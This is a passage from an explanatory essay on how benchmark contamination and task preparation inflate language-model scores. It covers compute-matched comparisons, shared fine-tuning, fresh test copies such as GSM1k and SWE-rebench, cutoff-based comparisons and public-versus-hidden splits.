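Lewis replied that both were worth trying but would be informative in only one direction. He expected the acceleration to survive, perhaps slightly reduced, if the index used only older benchmarks, and he would not count that as confirmation. If the acceleration depended heavily on such modelling choices, he would take that as much stronger evidence against it. But he had pointed out in a footnote to the post that using fewer benchmarks adds noise, so the acceleration might vanish from the estimates even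 if it was real.

Scoring each model only on benchmarks older than it prevents builders from designing a test around an existing model, but it keeps the benchmarks that the model's developer could have trained for, which is the bigger problem for a study of releases. Scoring each model only on benchmarks released after it would exclude direct preparation. Researchers could calculate the index both ways. If it rose faster on the older benchmarks, preparation would be one explanation, but the same gap would appear if builders filtered out questions that current models can answer.

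Charlie's other suggestion is closer to a direct test of a release effect, but it would miss preparation that raises every newer model's log-odds by the same amount. Detecting that requires a separate term for a shift after release, like γ in the AIME regression, and models with scores on both older and newer benchmarks than themselves. The latest models have scores almost entirely on older benchmarks, so their scores can't be used to distinguish greater capability from better preparation for all the benchmarks.

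## Comparing older and newer models at equal training compute

Newer models are usually trained with more compute than older ones, which is the most obvious reason they score higher on a benchmark. When developers publish a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, researchers can estimate its training compute without using other benchmarks to measure general progress. They can then compare older and newer models trained with the same amount of compute. If the newer models still score higher, extra compute is not the reason.

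The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two models count as a close match in training compute.

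Matching on compute removes only part of general progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed the same, compared with 0.55 units overall. The remaining progress comes partly from better methods, better data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The formula leaves out the teacher's training, so a distilled model looks very efficient. Task preparation also raises scores at equal compute, and researchers need a further step to separate it from the other causes.

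### The gap between older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose multiple-choice experiment came up earlier, took that further step with the same 56 base models. Their main tests were MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four-option questions, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the number of training tokens is known for each.

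The researchers divided the models at November 2023. Their list has 34 models from before that month, two from the month itself and 20 from 2024. They chose this date because at about that time developers' technical reports began to describe practices that amount to task preparation. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data (examples of requests with good responses) to pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of data for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

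Developers can prepare models for a benchmark more directly during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that converts benchmark examples and pretraining documents into the same numerical form, so developers can favour documents that resemble the benchmark.

To measure the gap at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation:

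A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute and r is the score expected from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and after that each tenfold increase in compute adds α to accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute.

In an invented example, r is 25%, c is 22 (meaning 10^22 FLOP) and α is 15 points. An older model with 10^23 FLOP would score 40%. If θ is 7.3 points, a newer model with the same compute would score 47.3%, and an older one would need about three times as much compute to match it.

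In the real data, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both gaps were statistically significant, with margins of error that allowed for similarities between models of the same family.

### Giving every model the same preparation

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both amounts are small compared with pretraining. Three passes through the multiple-choice data come to about 90 million tokens, or 0.03% of the smallest pretraining set in the study.

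Afterwards, the gap was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar training. Older models gained far more, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by more than ten points.

The result may have arisen only because the fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models. To check, the researchers tried five learning rates (how far the parameters move at each step) on each newer model and used the best one, leaving the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones on MMLU to half a point ahead.

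Equal preparation also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023. The researchers drew one curve through the older models' best scores at each level of compute and another through the best scores of all models, then measured the area between the curves. After fine-tuning, this area shrank about sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08. By this measure, most of the apparent progress per unit of compute came from task preparation.

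### Recreating the gap on purpose

If preparation explains the gap, preparing older models should produce the same gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, copied each and fine-tuned only the copies. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The researchers expected this larger lead because every copy had the extra training, while some of the newer models may not have. Fine-tuning both groups on the task data then removed the copies' advantage.

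They also changed the format of the questions. On multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models led until all the models had trained on the multiple-choice data. On MMLU, the researchers replaced multiple choice with cloze, the usual format of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in which the model sees no list of options. The newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to an insignificant 0.8, so although they were better at multiple choice, they did not seem to know more.

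| Comparison | Gap before shared fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without preparation, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without preparation, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
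| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

### The causal diagram and its assumptions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also present their reasoning as a causal diagram with four variables: recency, compute, task preparation and accuracy. Recency affects compute and preparation because developers' choices about both change over time. Compute can also affect preparation, since a larger pretraining set may contain more task data. All three affect accuracy.

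Shared fine-tuning is supposed to bring every model to the same level of preparation. If it does, any gap that remains at equal compute is the direct effect of recency, meaning everything about newer models other than compute and preparation. The part of the gap that disappears is the effect through preparation. Using a slightly more flexible curve for compute, the researchers estimated the effect through preparation at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. They estimated the direct effect at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is therefore compatible with a direct effect of up to about six points in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a real improvement in methods or data.

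These estimates assume that the shared fine-tuning prepares every model to saturation, the point at which more preparation no longer helps. Otherwise, models already prepared during pretraining would keep an advantage. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that the fine-tuning was sufficient, but this argument is partly circular because their catching up is also the main finding.

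Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead less on two harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, the lead fell by 19%, to 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. On the hardest problems in MATH, the lead fell by a third but stayed significant, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained much less mathematical notation. The remaining leads could reflect incomplete preparation or real improvement.

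Another assumption is that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including task data in pretraining. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups therefore had similar scores at a given compute, but they could still differ in other ways.

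The diagram also treats fine-tuning as changing only preparation. That is plausible for MMLU, where the cloze result suggests that the gap came from the answer format. But fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably also makes a model somewhat better at mathematics. If newer models had similar problems in pretraining, part of their 19-point lead on GSM8K was a real improvement at school mathematics, even though older models could gain it with little extra training.

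A direct effect near zero may also be the sum of two effects that cancel out. For a fixed amount of compute, one ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the best performance, and many newer models are far above it. Qwen2-0.5B had about 24,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for Pythia-12B. Developers accept this inefficiency because small models are cheaper to run. This inefficiency should have made the newer models perform worse at equal compute, so something else about them may have improved enough to compensate.

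The equation gives newer models the same lead at every level of compute, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and Lynch, 2025) found that some improvements help more as compute grows. Its clearest case is the change from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer. This is only a mild concern here, because all 56 models are Transformers and the paper found that the benefit of many other improvements depends little on compute.

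### Later tests of equal preparation

Some of the same researchers have since applied the adjustment more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's own training data, and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards (Kendall's τ of 0.52 and 0.76). After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models' values on that factor rose with pretraining compute.

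This fits the idea that unequal preparation had been distorting the comparisons. Another result helps answer the objection that heavy fine-tuning might erase real differences between models. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. This ranking agreed closely with the models' benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the final rankings seem to reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. However, the researchers did not compare models by date. They also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, so the method may work less well on benchmarks in general.

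In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) criticise the method's dependence on its training data. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The original study used hundreds of times as many mathematics examples, which may have reduced this problem, but many benchmarks don't have that much training data available.

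Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question, rewarding correct answers. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without using the answer key. The model generates 32 responses to each question, and they reward those that match the most common answer. When they trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models were not just learning particular questions.

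They used this method to test whether equal preparation works for reasoning models. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in mathematical reasoning had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's. This lead almost vanished after equal preparation. One exception, a version distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, so distillation may add ability that a short period of practice cannot.

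The size of the drop is uncertain because the models' own developers reported most of the scores from before the additional practice, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. One fine-tuned Llama model had a reported score of 50.0% on MATH-500 but scored 46.3% after the additional practice, which suggests that the test conditions differed. Wang and Heckel also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length. The practice they gave the base models resembles the training that produced many of the reasoning versions. The base models' improvement therefore shows that the gain is easy to reproduce, but it could still be a real gain in reasoning.

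### Why the gap is not a release effect

MMLU came out in 2020 and GSM8K in 2021, two to three years before the date that divides older models from newer ones, so almost all the "older" models were built when both benchmarks were already public. The 7-point and 19-point gaps therefore measure a change in late 2023 in how developers trained models. Release made it possible to prepare for these tests, but something else must explain why preparation increased when it did. One possible cause, which the study did not examine, is the Open LLM Leaderboard. The company Hugging Face started it in 2023, and it ranked open-weight models on both tests.

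The delay also affects other designs, such as trend-break tests. A test that followed MMLU for only a year after its release would have missed this wave of preparation, while a four-year test would have detected it but could not easily have attributed it to the release.

One benchmark in the study, GPQA, happened to be released at the dividing date, November 2023. It is the set of science questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. If its release prompted developers to prepare for it, the newer models' lead should be unusually large on GPQA. The table gives their lead on each test as a share of the difference between the best and worst models.

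| Benchmark | Year of release | Newer models' lead as a share of the range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 25.0% |
| MMLU | 2020 | 15.3% |
| GPQA | 2023 | 14.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 13.7% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 2023 | 12.1% |
| MATH Level 5 | 2021 | 10.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2022 | 9.7% |

The newer models' lead on GPQA is close to their leads on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro works much like a placebo test because developers had finished nearly all of these models by the time it came out in June 2024. Developers had probably prepared the newer models for multiple-choice questions in general, and the lead on GPQA vanished after the shared fine-tuning. This is weak evidence against a large GPQA release effect among small open-weight models, whose developers had at most seven months to respond. Developers of leading closed models could have responded differently.

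### Moving the dividing line to a release date

To study a release, researchers would set N to 1 for models whose developers had time to respond to the new benchmark and 0 for models finished before it came out. They would measure the gap at equal compute before and after shared fine-tuning, on the new benchmark and on comparison tests. The drop in the gap on the new benchmark measures the newer models' extra preparation. Some of this would have happened without the release, so they would subtract the drop on the comparison tests:

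extra preparation after release = (drop in the gap on the released benchmark) − (drop in the gap on comparison tests)

Suppose the newer models' lead on the released benchmark falls from 9 points to 2 after fine-tuning, while their lead on the comparison tests falls from 5 points to 1. The drops are 7 and 4 points, so the release would account for 3 points of preparation. Like other comparisons between benchmarks, this calculation assumes parallel trends and would miss any preparation that raised both sets of scores equally.

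The older and newer models need to cover overlapping ranges of training compute, or the estimate will depend on extending the curve beyond the data. A study should also include chat models, since developers are likely to respond to a benchmark by fine-tuning before they train a new base model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their main analysis on 36 chat and instruction-tuned models and found the same pattern with smaller gaps.

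Fine-tuning all models on the same task examples could also help with older models that score no better than guessing. On MMLU, models from before November 2023 began to beat guessing at about 10^22 FLOP of training compute, but at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP after fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples. Fine-tuned scores could therefore extend the trend for older models to models whose ordinary scores are all near chance. However, this would be the trend in ability after fine-tuning, not the trend in ordinary scores.

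Matching on compute can remove part of the effect being measured. If a benchmark attracts investment and developers spend the money on larger training runs, the extra compute is a result of the release, but the comparison treats it as general progress. Christiano expected investment to be the main way information about capabilities speeds up AI, so a study that matches on compute cannot settle that part of the dispute.

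The extra computing time is manageable for small models. Fine-tuning in the original study took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for testing. Wang and Heckel found that, for one small model on GSM8K, the whole evaluation took 32 times as long as ordinary testing with the original method and 6.6 times as long with theirs. But their method does not suit programming tasks, because correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote means little. They have not tried it on agents. Neither version is therefore ready for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified or the Remote Labor Index, which are closer to the abilities that worry critics of publication.

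### Closed models and unknown compute

The design works best for open-weight models with published training details, but the strongest models are mostly closed. Their developers often do not disclose training compute, so researchers need good estimates of it to compare these models at equal compute. Zhang and colleagues note that some companies also make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and without fine-tuning access researchers cannot equalise preparation. They usually cannot look for preparation in the training data either, because outsiders rarely have access to it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public statistics even on how much their training data overlap with the tests.

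Leaving out closed models can also distort a comparison. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which tracks the compute needed to reach a given score, omits closed models that lack good compute estimates. Scher acknowledges in the comments that OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's performance tier and may have used less compute than Grok 3. Including o1 would have made progress at that level look slower.

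Even a correct count of parameters and pretraining tokens can underestimate the compute used to train recent models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. The formula leaves out post-training unless researchers add those tokens, and generating responses during post-training also takes compute. In the invented example above, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, underestimating the newer models' compute by a factor of three would make them appear about 7 points better than they are at equal compute, which is as large as the MMLU gap.

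Reasoning models can also score higher by using more compute when they answer, so researchers would have to match the models on that compute too, or test each one at several token budgets.

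## Comparing the released test with a fresh copy of it

Researchers who can't fine-tune a model can still check whether its score depends on the specific questions that were released. They write new questions using the original procedure, keep them from developers, and score the same models on both sets. A model that learned the released questions in training should do worse on the new ones.

The gap between the two scores has three possible sources:

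released score − fresh score = effect of item exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

A model whose training ended before the original release cannot have learned from either set, unless the questions came from public sources. Apart from chance, its gap shows only the difference in difficulty, so researchers can subtract it:

effect of item exposure ≈ (gap for newer models) − (gap for models older than the released test)

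Suppose a newer model scores 80% on the released test and 72% on the copy, while an older model scores 40% and 35%. The older model's gap is 0.21 in log-odds. If the copy is harder for the newer model by the same amount, the added difficulty would lower its score from 80% to 76.4%, and item exposure would account for the other 4.4 points of the 8-point gap.

Some of that remainder may come from selection. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on the released test tends to pick a version that was lucky on its questions, even if none of the ten was trained on them.

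### What fresh tests show for current models

Coding tests provide most of the recent evidence. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the method used to build SWE-bench. Their software searches GitHub for bug reports, the code changes that fixed them and the tests that check each fix. The benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects, and every model used the same simple scaffold. They compared the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores.

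The copy is not exact, however, because people had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to label the quality of theirs. Its labels for whether a task's tests were sound matched those of human annotators only 67% of the time. Any remaining faulty tasks lower every model's score, whether or not the original benchmark was in its training data.

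This makes the raw gap hard to interpret. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. Few people would attribute the whole 29.5-point difference to exposure to the released test.

They measured familiarity more directly by disguising the original tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. With these changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 11.2 points, and the drops for four models ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes to the fresh tasks left its score at 17.3%, which suggests that the changes themselves don't make tasks harder.

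That check is weak, because Chen and colleagues ran it on only one model, and its 17.3% score represents just 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had reduced the score in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved about 14, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Renaming also caused most of the drop on the original tasks. A model could know the names used in a popular project such as Django from its public code even if nobody had released SWE-bench, so only part of the drop can be an effect of the release.

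Newer models show similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two of them on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. However, the altered versions are edits of existing tasks, not new tasks built by the original method. Remembering the old solution could mislead a model on an edited task, and we can't tell from only two recent models how much harder the edits made the tasks.

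The same paper found direct proof of exposure in some base models. When allowed to keep writing after answering one question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions and their answers word for word. It did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9% and 0.8%. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but this is a worst case, since the model could probably solve many of those problems without having seen them. Testing it on a fresh copy would show how much exposure raised its score.

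Mathematics contests produce a new test of the same kind every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. It used human contestants' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If contestants at a given rank scored 60% one year and 50% the next, a model that scored 60% in the first year should score about 50% in the second.

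Many models did better on the 2024 problems than this adjustment predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in the training data.

A difference of 10 points could come from the choice of problems, because each edition of AIME has only 30. For a model that scores 80%, that choice can give the difference between two editions a standard error of up to 10 points. Testing more models doesn't remove this error, since they all answer the same problems. The human results correct for it only to the extent that people and AI find the same problems hard. Balunovic and colleagues also found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, so even the new edition was not completely unseen.

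### Matching the difficulty of the copy

Researchers first developed this design for image recognition, after nearly a decade of work on the same test images, because they worried that models were fitted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They then extended the comparison to more models and to ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

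The researchers drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection used to build the original dataset, and two of them labelled the images by the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to check the labels. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking hardly changed.

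| Test and method | Original score | Score on the copy | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.62 |

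Recht and colleagues argued that if years of tuning on the test images had caused the drop, later models should have lost more than earlier ones. Instead, later models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models generalized poorly to them.

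In log-odds, however, the best models lost more than the older methods, as the table shows. Tuning could explain this, but so could small faults in the copy. For example, if 1% of the new CIFAR-10 images had wrong labels, correcting for them would reduce the best model's loss from 1.06 to about 0.81, close to the older method's. The stable ranking is better evidence against heavy tuning because it doesn't depend on the scale.

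In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the copy's builders had matched difficulty. The builders had shown each image to about ten crowd workers, recorded the share who agreed with its label, and chosen new images whose shares matched those of the originals. Ten votes give a noisy measurement, and the original images had already passed a quality filter, while the candidates for the copy had not. A candidate with a high share was therefore more likely than an original with the same share to have got it by luck. This is the same regression to the mean that affects questions chosen because a model failed them.

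In a simple model of the process, the copy is a mixture of images as clear as the originals and images typical of the unfiltered candidates. The share of clear images is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe how clarity varies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten workers per image and 91% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 workers per image and found that it averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues had equated the ImageNet drop with roughly five years of progress, so attributing it to item exposure would have put an estimate off by years.

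### GSM1k and the check with older models

For language models, the best-known copy is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*) had people write the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all reviews, and the researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

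The match between GSM1k and GSM8K was checked in several ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, a separate group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the copy may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. Testing such models is the natural check, but the result is weak evidence here because both models are so bad at arithmetic that a moderate difference in difficulty would hardly change their scores.

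The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families showed some drop, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or none. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores near 80%, the gap has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

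Zhang, Da and colleagues then tested whether memorisation explained the drops. If it did, models with larger drops should also assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K. The correlation was 0.36, so memorisation probably played a part. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on reasoning that closely resembled GSM8K solutions without using the problems themselves. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

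A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and Zhang, Da and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They suspected that the model had become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems as well as the released ones.

Flawed questions in a copy can create a false gap in scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025) altered GSM8K problems, for instance by adding irrelevant details, and models did much worse on the altered versions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing questions in which the added detail could reasonably have affected the answer made the drop much smaller.

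Language models can write copies cheaply, but the difficulty of those copies is hard to control. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from source documents and tested eight models on them. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score as on the originals. Without older models to measure the extra difficulty, the drop in scores can't be used to estimate exposure. The unchanged order suggests that no model had gained much more from the original questions than the models ranked next to it. Such a copy could help find a model with unusual exposure, but it would miss exposure that helped all eight equally.

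A copy is also fresh only while it is private. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so developers of later models may have trained on GSM1k as well as the original test. A study that follows a benchmark for several years will need new copies.

### Questions from before and after a model's cutoff

Researchers can also do without a copy by comparing a model's scores on existing questions published before and after its knowledge cutoff. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts and colleagues did this with Project Euler puzzles, and Li and Flanigan (2024) applied the same comparison to whole datasets. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming-contest problems, made the comparison routine. Its paper reported that some models did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs.

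The design needs no older models, but it assumes that earlier and later questions are equally hard. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on mathematics olympiad problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. Only a fifth of the problems were newer than the cutoff, and for some contests models did as well or better on the later ones. Differences in difficulty between years could account for much of this.

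*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result can also depend on how researchers write the questions. They used a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems that each needed several steps of reasoning. The papers spanned 26 months, a period that included the cutoffs of all eight models tested. Scores rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoffs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8), whereas they should have fallen if exposure to the papers helped. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models' results as independent even though the models answered the same questions.

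The researchers then made cloze questions from 400 of the same papers by deleting key terms from the abstracts and asking three models to fill them in. This time scores fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier study, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The decline on LiveCodeBench also disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o when a language model reworded the problems, even though the same solutions still worked.

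The absence of a decline therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't exposed. A model may have memorized a paper's wording in training, which helps it answer fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions but not reworded ones. *Test of Time* tested this with OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose developers publish its training data. For 40 papers in that data, the study estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the cloze questions but only 17.5% of the reworded ones.

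Easier questions could also hide a decline. The researchers suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which would raise scores on later questions. Fine-tuning on material from after the stated cutoff could also hide a decline.

A difference around the cutoff can also greatly overstate how much exposure a benchmark's release caused, because contest problems and scientific papers are online whether or not a benchmark includes them. This is less of a problem when the builders wrote the questions themselves and published them on a known date.

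### How much of the effect comes from the released questions

In the invented example for comparison benchmarks, models scored 63.0% a year after the release, while the expected score without the release was 57.3%. The release had moved progress forward by 1.7 months, given a general pace of 0.14 log-odds a month. Suppose the builders wrote their own questions, and the same models score 60% on a fresh copy of equal difficulty.

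| | Score | Log-odds | Months ahead of the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without the release | 57.3% | 0.29 | 0 |
| Fresh copy | 60.0% | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Released test | 63.0% | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The gap between the two tests is 0.13 in log-odds, so about 0.9 of the 1.7 months is specific to the released questions. The other 0.8 months carries over to new questions of the same kind.

Estimating this split precisely takes a large copy. With 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of the three-point gap is about 2 points, or 0.6 months, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Halving the error takes four times as many questions in both sets. Subtracting the gap for older models also removes some of the error that comes from which questions happened to be in each set.

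Even a perfect copy cannot show whether the remaining 0.8 months reflects greater ability, because preparing for the format and subject that the two tests share raises both scores. Developers can even use fresh tasks to prepare. Badertdinov and colleagues published their benchmark along with more than 21,000 tasks, made by the same process, for developers to train coding agents on.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) measured how much of this kind of advantage remains on a fresh copy of the test. It studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which models find rewritten versions of mathematics problems. Training on examples made with the benchmark's own recipe gave a model a lead, even when the training data didn't include the test items. Rewriting the correct matches with that recipe removed less than a quarter of the lead, and rewriting them with several different prompts removed less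 than two-fifths. Part of the lead disappeared on real duplicates not written by a language model. Researchers who want to detect task preparation therefore need questions that test the same ability but are produced by a different process.

If the models in the example had also scored 63% on the copy, item exposure could not explain any of the 1.7 months. The whole effect could still come from task preparation, better underlying ability or a faster overall pace.

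## Comparing public benchmarks with hidden ones

Researchers who write a fresh copy of a benchmark after its release have to match the original's difficulty. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by writing all the questions at once, publishing some and hiding the rest. If they choose at random which questions to hide, the two parts are equally hard on average, and a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably learned from it. A small gap can still arise by chance. With 1,000 questions split evenly, the gap for a model that scores about 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

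Other studies compare whole public benchmarks with whole hidden ones. These studies can include many more benchmarks, but the benchmarks also differ in subject, age, size and difficulty, any of which could explain a difference in scores.

### SWE-bench Verified, where every question was public

SWE-bench Verified had no hidden part, so OpenAI had to look for exposure in other ways, starting with the benchmark's faulty tests. Some of these tests check for details that the task description leaves out, such as the name of a new function. A programmer working from the description would rarely guess these details, but a model trained on the original fix may reproduce them.

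OpenAI first noticed this contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

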